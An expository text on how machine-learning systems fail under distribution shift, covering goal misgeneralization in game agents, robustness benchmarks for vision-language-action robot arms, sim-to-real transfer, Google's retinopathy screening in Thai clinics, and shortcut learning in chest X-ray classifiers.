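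Langosco and colleagues also looked for the cue that had replaced the coin. Their training method uses an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted high reward near the wall at the end of the level, and showing it a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it ran through in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently just learned to go right, even though the critic had come to associate the wall with reward.

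Agents made similar substitutions in other games. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is correct unless the designer specifies whether colour or shape matters, and the training rewards did not distinguish between the two.

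In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find it elsewhere. The maze needed more variation, and the mouse continued to rely on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. These fixes were easy because the researchers knew which cue was wrong, but a developer who had not noticed that the coin never moved would have no reason to vary its position.

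### Losing the skill and losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure, it stops acting competently, for instance by falling into lava or getting stuck. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

They made the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal R. The probability of the path on that explanation is

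p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where the sum runs over all possible goals and η(R) is the probability of each goal before anyone sees the path. The other explanation is that the agent was following a fixed rule that aims at nothing, and p_device(τ) is the matching sum over such rules. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low but p_agent(τ) is the larger of the two.

In a small grid world, researchers studied an agent that walked to where its goal used to be. They calculated that its path was about 8 million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was not. For another agent, which had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability that it was goal-directed was only 7%. This calculation is impractical in environments much larger than a grid, so researchers usually have to judge by watching the agent.

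Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. But a loss of skill is already dangerous in machines that work near people today, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed. The distinction matters more for detecting failures. Suppose a hospital robot has always delivered medicines to a room at the end of a corridor. If the hospital moves the room and the robot gets stuck, somebody will notice, but if it travels smoothly to the old room and leaves the medicines there, everything may seem to be working.

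### Robot arms and the LIBERO benchmark

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Typical instructions are to put a bowl on a plate, or to open a drawer and put something in it. One group of ten tasks varies the positions of objects, another varies the kinds of object, and a third varies the goal. The remaining hundred tasks, ten of them longer, mix all three.

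Most of the policies tested on LIBERO learn from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues chose this method because reinforcement learning is difficult when the only reward comes when the task is completed. They supplied 50 demonstrations for each task, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm, and the policy learns to predict the person's next movement from what the robot senses. Failures on LIBERO are therefore evidence about learned robot policies in general, not reinforcement learning in particular.

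Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study whether a robot can keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. LIBERO has since become the standard way to rank finished models, but it no longer separates them well. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports average success rates on it between 96.5% and 98.1% for six current models.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test is also too close to the training data. A test task normally has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task, and the objects' starting positions differ only by amounts too small to see. If this is right, a 97% success rate measures how reliably a policy repeats the tasks it was trained on.

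### New cameras, starting positions and light

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO scenes, one at a time, in *LIBERO-Plus*. These are success rates for five of their ten models, as percentages:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | UniVLA | π0 | π0-FAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1 | 97.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 58.3 | 4.3 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
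| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 36.7 | 50.3 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 73.8 | 25.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1 | 76.5 | 34.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 87.9 | 59.1 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.8 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Background | 92.4 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 67.7 |

(*DeepInsight II* (2026) lists π0's published noise score as an unresolved issue.)

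Across the ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points, changing the arm's starting pose by 60, and changing the background by 23. RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning as well as demonstrations, but its score fell about as much as OpenVLA-OFT's.

The standard scores also poorly predicted which model would do better in altered scenes. UniVLA led π0-FAST by almost 10 points on ordinary LIBERO, but on the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which has 10,030 altered scenes, π0-FAST succeeded in 61.6% and UniVLA in 42.9%. This reversal is much stronger evidence against relying on rankings than one between models a point apart, although both tests are simulations.

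Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some were large. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or rotated it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Factory operators can rule out most such changes by bolting the camera in place, but they still need to know how much a small knock matters, and tests with graded changes are more helpful for that. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of GR00T-N1.7, a recent model, was 63%, 46% and 29% at three increasing levels of camera shift. Changes in brightness made almost no difference.

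A camera on the arm's wrist helps, because it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% after the outside camera moved, but a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. Three models still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks when Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view. But relying on the wrist camera can also be a weakness. In the simulated tests of *MolmoSpaces* (2026), covering it cut the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, to 2%, whereas covering the outside camera left it at 20%.

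Real changes also come together. When a cleaner moves a table, the camera angle, the light and the objects may all be different afterwards. Let s₀ be a policy's success rate in the ordinary scene, s₁ and s₂ its rates under two separate changes, and s₁₂ its rate under both. If the changes did independent harm, we would expect

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀.

If the effects of moving the camera and changing the layout of objects were independent, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with both changes would be 59.7 × 77.1 / 97.1 ≈ 47%. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes they tested and consistently found lower success than independence would predict. Testing changes one at a time therefore overestimates success in scenes where several things have changed.

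### Arms that ignore the instruction

Rewording an instruction lowered the models' success rates in LIBERO-Plus by only 25 points on average, less than almost any other change, but this does not show that the models understood language well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success on the tasks that vary the kind of object hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object.

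Blank instructions reportedly caused a large drop in performance only on the longer tasks. This is puzzling because LIBERO's ten goal tasks use the same objects in the same arrangement, so only the instruction identifies the task. But the results with swapped targets are hard to explain if the models were following the instructions.

Zhou and colleagues saw a more extreme form of the same behaviour. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. The arm made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. The model could already put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it consistently failed to do both in sequence.

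Their headline result is that models with success rates above 90% fell to 0% when objects were moved or tasks were changed. Changes to the appearance of objects or the background had smaller and more varied effects. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In the group of tasks that vary the goal, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after objects moved, and the other two never did. Ordinary LIBERO scores had not revealed that difference. The two altered benchmarks also give different results for moved objects, since most models in LIBERO-Plus lost only 15 to 25 points from changes in layout. The size of the drop depends heavily on how far the researchers move things.

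An arm that picks up the soup instead of the tomato sauce resembles the CoinRun agent, because it moves skilfully but has the wrong target. The grasp at empty air is harder to classify. The arm may be aiming for a place instead of an object, which would be goal misgeneralization, or it may be replaying a memorised movement, which Langosco and colleagues would count as a loss of capability. In either case, the arm could grab a person's hand if it were where the bottle used to be.

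### What more varied training achieved

According to *DIVA* (2026), the official LIBERO-Plus rules allow training only on the standard demonstrations, which do not include the altered scenes, so these policies had little chance to learn to handle them. The scores measure what a policy learns from that data, but a developer is free to collect better data.

Fei and colleagues did so by generating more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a new pose. The same software produced the extra demonstrations and the test scenes, so the gains probably overstate how well the policy would handle changes the software cannot produce.

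*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead changes how the policy expresses movements. Its model defines them relative to a frame of reference inferred from the current view, so the same grasp needs similar commands even when the viewpoint differs. The model scored 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose, where OpenVLA-OFT scored about half as much. Changed lighting had little effect, with a score of 98.3%.

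New tasks are still far harder than changed scenes. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five policies trained on LIBERO, including π0.5, on simulated factory work. Each policy failed all 360 of its attempts, which by the 3/n rule puts its true success rate below about 1%. No one should expect a policy trained on kitchen tasks to do factory work without further training, but a buyer could not tell this from its LIBERO score of over 90%.

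### Tests on real arms

Real-robot tests are slow, and small differences between laboratories can change the results. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a kit costing about $1,050 that lets laboratories repeat the same tests. It includes a small arm, two cameras and a light box that keeps the lighting constant. They supply 500 demonstrations of ten tasks and test familiar and changed scenes separately. For example, a policy trained to put bread on red and blue plates must put it on a yellow one. They argue that simulated benchmarks often make policies look better than they are on real hardware.

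*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real robot with its camera in a position absent from training. A policy trained on a mixture of other camera positions put headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. A new method, which trains the policy to choose consistent movements across views, raised this to 14 of 30. In a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to line up, the new method succeeded in all 30 attempts. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, which would be far too high for a robot handing tools to a surgeon.

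The camera problem in LIBERO-Plus therefore also occurs outside simulation, though it depends heavily on the task. For *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 paired trials, choosing their own tasks and settings. *RoboArena* reports that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests with fixed tasks in one place. Varied tasks and settings seem to improve a test for much the same reason that they improve training.

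### From simulation to a real drone

Despite the failures described so far, what a policy learns in simulation can be useful on real hardware. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence of this. The drone, Swift, had to fly a circuit at its physical limits while estimating its speed and position from its own sensors. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulator, combined with data from the physical world. Swift then raced three human champions on a real track, two of whom had won the world title in their leagues, and won several races against each.

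Walking robots have made the same transition. A team at ETH Zurich trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation, and the real robot then walked over mud, snow and rubble that the simulator had never modelled in detail. The controller sensed the ground through the robot's joints and used no cameras, so the unfamiliar look of a scene could not affect it.

Many such projects rely on domain randomisation. Instead of building one accurate simulator, the developer varies its properties at random during training. For a walking robot these might be the friction of the ground, the weight of the body and the delay in the motors. For a robot with a camera they might be colours, textures and lighting. If ξ stands for one set of properties and J(π, ξ) for the reward that policy π earns with them, training looks for the policy with the highest average,

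max over π of E[J(π, ξ)],

where the average is over the range of properties the developer has chosen. If the range is wide enough, the real world is just one more variation. If it is too narrow, the policy may still depend on something that is different in reality, and if it is too wide, the policy may become cautious and slow because it has to cope with conditions it will never meet.

The same principle held on a small scale in CoinRun, where agents learned to ignore what researchers had varied but had no protection against changes the researchers had not thought of. When Cobbe and colleagues covered random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles during training, a technique they compare to domain randomisation, agents did better on new levels. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to make most agents look for the coin.

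That is why successes have come mainly in narrow tasks. A drone race has one circuit and one aim, and the drone's developers can measure how the real machine differs from the simulated one. A walking robot mostly has to deal with forces at its feet, which a few numbers describe fairly well. For a robot arm in someone's kitchen, nobody knows how to list all the properties that would need to vary, because the arm has to recognise objects its developers have never seen, understand what the owner wants, and notice a child's hand on the worktop.

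The evidence for Swift's ability also came from real races, not its simulator score. The races showed that it could fly extremely fast, but race results are a poor measure of how often a drone crashes. A racing team can accept a drone that wins often and sometimes hits a gate, as long as a net protects the spectators.

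## An eye-disease screening system in Thai clinics

A screening system can be as accurate in clinics as in tests and still serve patients badly. In a 2016 test, Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease identified 97.5% of the retinal photographs that showed disease needing a referral. When nurses in 11 Thai clinics began using it, it rejected more than a fifth of their photographs as too poor to grade, and those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Yet in a trial with 7,651 Thai patients, it found more cases of sight-threatening disease than local retina specialists did.

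### How doctors grade the disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels become blocked or leak, and in the most advanced stage fragile new ones grow. Doctors can treat the disease if they catch it early, but otherwise it can cause irreversible blindness, according to Google's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*.

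Specialists grade photographs of the retina on a five-step scale. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, summarise what most guidelines recommend at each step. The last column shows how common each grade was in EyePACS-1, one of their test sets:

| Grade | Usual next step | Share of gradable images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Screening once a year | 82.5% |
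| Mild | Screening once a year | 9.6% |
| Moderate | Another examination in six months | 6.2% |
| Severe | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months | 0.6% |
| Proliferative | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months | 1.1% |

Graders also look for macular oedema, a swelling in the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision. An ordinary flat photograph doesn't show the swelling, so they look for deposits that leaking vessels leave near the centre. "Referable" disease means moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema, or both.

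Ophthalmologists can grade the same image differently. The eight who graded EyePACS-1 were unanimous on only 19.6% of the images that the majority called referable. A model's score on these images therefore measures its agreement with a panel whose members often disagreed.

### The 2016 evaluation

Gulshan and colleagues developed the model on 128,175 photographs from a US screening network and three Indian eye hospitals. Fifty-four US ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded the photographs, with three to seven of them grading each one.

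The researchers tested the model on two other collections. EyePACS-1 has 9,963 photographs from 4,997 patients in the same US network. Messidor-2 has 1,748 photographs from 874 patients at three French hospitals that had supplied no training photographs. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each test photograph without seeing one another's answers, and the majority decision counted as correct.

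For each photograph, the model produces a number between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a patient needs a referral. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for two thresholds:

| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EyePACS-1 | High sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| EyePACS-1 | High specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Messidor-2 | High sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |
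| Messidor-2 | High specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |

A screening programme would normally use the high-sensitivity threshold. On EyePACS-1, that threshold missed about 17 of the 683 referable images and raised about 535 false alarms. The other threshold missed 66 and raised 150 false alarms.

This was a more demanding test than scoring a model on a random share of its own data, since the photographs came from several kinds of camera and one collection came from another country. But the scores in the table cover only photographs that the specialists judged fully gradable. Gulshan and colleagues excluded 1,158 of the 9,946 usable EyePACS-1 images, or 12%, because they fell short of that standard. Messidor-2 had only three such images, so it was a poor test of the model's performance on bad photographs.

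In a separate analysis of EyePACS-1, ungradable photographs counted as a reason for referral. At the high-sensitivity threshold, sensitivity was 96.7%, but specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%. The model therefore flagged about 16% of the photographs that gave no reason for referral, up from about 7%.

Gulshan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether the model was feasible to use in clinics and whether it improved care. In 2018 Verily, a sister company of Google, received a CE mark for the tool, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) notes that such approvals focus mainly on accuracy and do not require evidence that patients do better.

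### Eleven clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 are retina specialists. Half of these doctors practise in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. The health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year.

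Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when this programme began using Google's system. Over eight months, they visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

Before the clinics had the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt able to recognise disease but not to grade its severity. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually received the results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious photographs by instant message and got an answer within days, sometimes hours. MIT Technology Review reports waits of up to ten weeks.

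With the new system, the nurse uploaded the photographs and could in principle get a result within ten minutes, while the patient was still there. Nurses expected to learn from the results. One said that doctors "don't believe us," and nurses also expected to use the results to support assessments that doctors dismissed.

The system sped up screening when it worked, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some clinics had no room suitable for retinal photography. Blurs and dark areas can hide features a grader needs to see. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected images, and they were particularly frustrated when they saw no sign of disease themselves. Patients whose images were rejected had to travel to another clinic, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take a day off work.

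Slow internet connections caused further delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With one photograph of each eye, uploading alone would take two to three minutes per patient, so a nurse could screen at most 20 to 30 people an hour. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m. That is 12 minutes per patient, so there must have been other delays, such as retakes or failed connections.

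### Why the system rejected so many photographs

Google had deliberately set a minimum picture quality to avoid wrong answers, so the rejections in the Thai clinics were not simply a sign that the model had been trained only on good photographs. That is a common explanation, given by MIT Technology Review and by *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), an academic review of medical AI in places with few resources, which refers to "high-quality lab images". Gulshan and colleagues' figures make it doubtful. Many of their training pictures came from ordinary screening, and of the roughly 70,000 that the graders checked for quality, only 75% were fully gradable. However, Google kept working on the model after 2016, as Sayres and Krause (2018) describe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, so the Thai clinics may have used a version with different training.

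Unusable photographs are also common outside Thailand. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt by other researchers to reproduce Google's model, cites an estimate that a quarter of the images in a public EyePACS collection are ungradable, for example because they are out of focus, too dark or too bright. In a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, according to MDedge. The specialist clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The two groups of patients may also have differed, but the gap suggests that a developer who tests a model on photographs from specialist clinics will underestimate how many it will reject elsewhere.

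### What a rejected photograph costs

Leaving poor photographs out of a test set is reasonable, because if eight specialists cannot tell whether an eye is diseased, there is no reliable answer to score the model against. In a clinic, rejecting such photographs is also safer than guessing, because a false all-clear could delay treatment until the patient has lost some sight.

In a clinic, however, somebody still has to find out whether the patient is ill. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 80 have referable disease, and the system gives no result for 200. If disease is equally common in both groups, 64 of the 80 get a result and the system finds 97.5% of them, or about 62. The other 16 depend on a follow-up visit. Let r be the share of patients without a result, s the sensitivity on gradable photographs, and a the share of patients without a result who attend the follow-up. If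 the specialist finds every case, then

overall sensitivity = (1 − r) × s + r × a.

| Patients who attend, out of 200 | Cases found, out of 80 | Overall sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 78 | 98% |
| 150 | 74 | 93% |
| 100 | 70 | 88% |
| 0 | 62 | 78% |

If half of these patients stay at home, the screening programme misses 12% of the disease instead of 2.5%, although the model's accuracy has not changed. It would miss more if people with poor photographs were more likely to have the disease, which is plausible because cataracts and small pupils make photography harder and are both more common in older patients. If the disease were twice as common among people with poor photographs and half of them attended, overall sensitivity would be about 82%.

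The example applies the rejection rate to patients, but Beede and colleagues' figure of more than a fifth refers to images. Assuming that every patient has two photographs, that one rejection is enough to require a visit, and that rejections are independent, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of patients would have to travel. If half of them went, overall sensitivity would be 80%. A dark room or a cataract often spoils both pictures, which would bring the share of patients who have to travel closer to 20%, and successful retakes would lower it further.

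Under the old arrangement, an ophthalmologist would have looked at these photographs remotely, even if the answer took weeks. The new system could therefore be worse for a patient whose photograph was rejected. After seeing this problem, the researchers changed the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether a visit was necessary (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020). If the specialists could settle half of the 200 cases this way without missing any disease, and half of the remaining 100 patients attended a visit, overall sensitivity would rise from 88% to 93%.

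### The prospective Thai trial

Beede and colleagues studied how people used the system. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate trial of its accuracy, run at nine primary care sites in the Thai national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The analysis covered 7,651 patients, who received their results and any referral immediately. As a safeguard, regional retina specialists checked every image.

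The researchers compared the system and these specialists with the judgments of a further panel of retina specialists. The target was vision-threatening disease, which means severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema:

| Measure | System | Regional specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

Of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system missed about 9 and the specialists about 15, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Their specificity was almost the same. The system's 91.4% sensitivity is not comparable with the 97.5% from 2016, because the earlier test used a broader definition of disease and counted images instead of patients.

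The result is less precise than the number of patients suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from 93.0% to 96.2%, about as wide as a simple random sample of 750 people would give. With 7,651 people, it would extend only half a percentage point either way. The comparison probably included fewer patients, or results varied a good deal between sites. Still, the trial is strong evidence that the model could recognise the disease in ordinary Thai clinics at least as well as the specialists available there.

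Even with good accuracy, the programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes and referred the same share, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment. That would be roughly 570 for each ophthalmologist in the country, on top of their other patients.

In their commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept the accuracy results but call several expected benefits "implied but unproven", including that patients are more likely to follow a referral if they receive it on the spot. They also point out that the trial's second readers were retina specialists, unlike the graders in the Thai programme, with whom specificity might be lower. Earlier detection also helps little if the health service cannot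 treat the people diagnosed.

Other companies' systems have not always kept their accuracy in ordinary use. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports that algorithms from five companies, not including Google, performed worse than the companies claimed when researchers tested them on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The Thai result is evidence for Google's model and cannot replace a local test of another model.

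### Faults in the model and faults in its use

The trial helps explain what went wrong in the 11 clinics. The model recognised disease well, and its main weakness was rejecting some photographs that a clinician might have been able to read. Beede writes that experienced clinicians can allow for poor lighting, and that AI systems need training to do the same. Google could train the model on more poor-quality photographs or lower the quality threshold, though a lower threshold risks more wrong answers. To set the threshold well, researchers would need to know how many rejected photographs specialists can grade, and how often the model would grade those correctly.

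The other problems came from how the clinics had to use the system. Google's software ran on distant servers, so a slow connection delayed every patient, regardless of the model's accuracy. The study's protocol sent everyone with a rejected photograph to an ophthalmologist, and the researchers changed that rule without retraining the model. Better lighting or a trained photographer would have reduced rejections. Google later held workshops in which nurses, camera operators and retina specialists designed new procedures for future sites.

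A retinal test set could not have measured the upload time or the distance to the nearest specialist. But the 2016 evaluation did show that 12% of the US photographs were not fully gradable. Someone planning a Thai programme could have used that share to estimate how many patients would have such photographs, and asked where those patients would be referred.

### Wider use in Thailand and India

Poor photographs caused similar trouble in India, where a hospital was testing the system. HealthExec quotes a Wall Street Journal report that pictures from field clinics were often too poor for the system to give a diagnosis.

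Google has since licensed the model to Perceptra, a Thai medical imaging company, and to Forus Health and AuroLab in India. HLTH (2024) reports that the partners aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, once local regulators approve the system. Google says the model had already supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, so the partners would have to average about that many a year. The total shows that clinics continued to adopt the system after its difficult start, but it does not measure how many people had photographs the system could grade, attended their referrals, or kept their sight as a result.

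Some Thai researchers have begun to measure more than accuracy. A trial that Syfrah (2022) lists as completed was designed to record the share of patients who followed their referrals and the system's downtime, failure rate and cost. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening System* (Kongmalai and Opaswattana, 2026) describes a randomised trial of another system, DeepEye, at a hospital in Suphanburi province. The trial compared screening time as well as accuracy.

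## Medical images and answers drawn from the wrong cues

The Thai trial tested Google's model on the kind of patients it would be used on. Without such a test, a high score can come from cues that have little to do with disease. In one experiment, a rule that predicted pneumonia using only the hospital where an X-ray was taken scored 0.86, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered two-thirds of a medical journal's picture questions correctly without the pictures. But researchers can measure how well such software works in use, as a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women did.

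### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on new patients. External validation means testing a medical model on patients from sites that supplied none of its training data.

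They scored the networks by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the chance of ranking a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it:

| Training hospitals | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

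Zech and colleagues compared scores at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals five times. In three of these comparisons, the score was significantly lower at the unfamiliar hospital. The other two involved Indiana, which had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop in score.

The network's score of 0.931 on the combined patients, in the last row, is odd because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

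### How the hospital gives away the answer

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A network that can identify which hospital an X-ray came from can therefore use the hospital to predict pneumonia instead of relying on signs of the disease.

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 3,000, of which 30 show pneumonia. A rule rates every X-ray from A as suspicious and every X-ray from B as harmless. Now pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without:

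- In 73.6% of such pairs, the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- In 24.7%, both are from the same hospital, so the rule has to guess and is right half the time.
- In the other 1.7%, the ill patient is from B and the healthy one from A, so the rule is wrong.

The AUC is 0.736 + 0.247/2 ≈ 0.86, although the rule cannot tell ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital. At a third hospital, its AUC would be 0.5. When Zech and colleagues applied this kind of rule to their combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set, the AUC was 0.861.

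Their networks could certainly have used this shortcut, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was the small metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which looks different at each hospital. But most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem.

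A network could even separate portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model trained only on one hospital's patients can therefore also use the department where an X-ray was taken as a cue for pneumonia.

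### Changing only the disease rates

To test whether the networks really relied on the hospital, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group overall, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
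| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals, but with unequal rates it scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. The ranking of the five networks reversed completely, so a buyer who chose the network that scored best at the training hospitals would have got the one that scored worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, and networks with neighbouring scores could easily change places, but the reversal is still a serious problem for the view that rankings carry over.

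In practice, the loss would mean many more false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the thresholds to find about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The network trained on both hospitals' full data correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the combined test set, but only 23% in Indiana. It found 38 of the 39 cases there and raised about 2,900 false alarms.

However, that network also had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks each trained at a single hospital. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think pooling the hospitals' data made the network worse. Its score of 0.931 is still not a good guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

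The hospitals differed in their patients as well as their X-ray machines. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. These labels may account for some of the differences between hospitals in the first table, but they cannot explain why changing the disease rates alone had such a large effect.

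### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee imitated these systems to find out what the networks had learned. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from a public collection, many of them cut out of figures in scientific papers, and their negatives came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly separated ill patients from healthy ones.

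The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a network on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region. They expected this to leave fewer shortcuts, but this network also scored much worse on images from other sources.

They ruled out network size as the cause, because simpler networks had the same problem. The gap also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which suggests that the Spanish cases were not just harder to see.

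They then edited the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the network's answers far more than swapping random patches of the same size. In one negative X-ray, the new marker multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the estimated odds.

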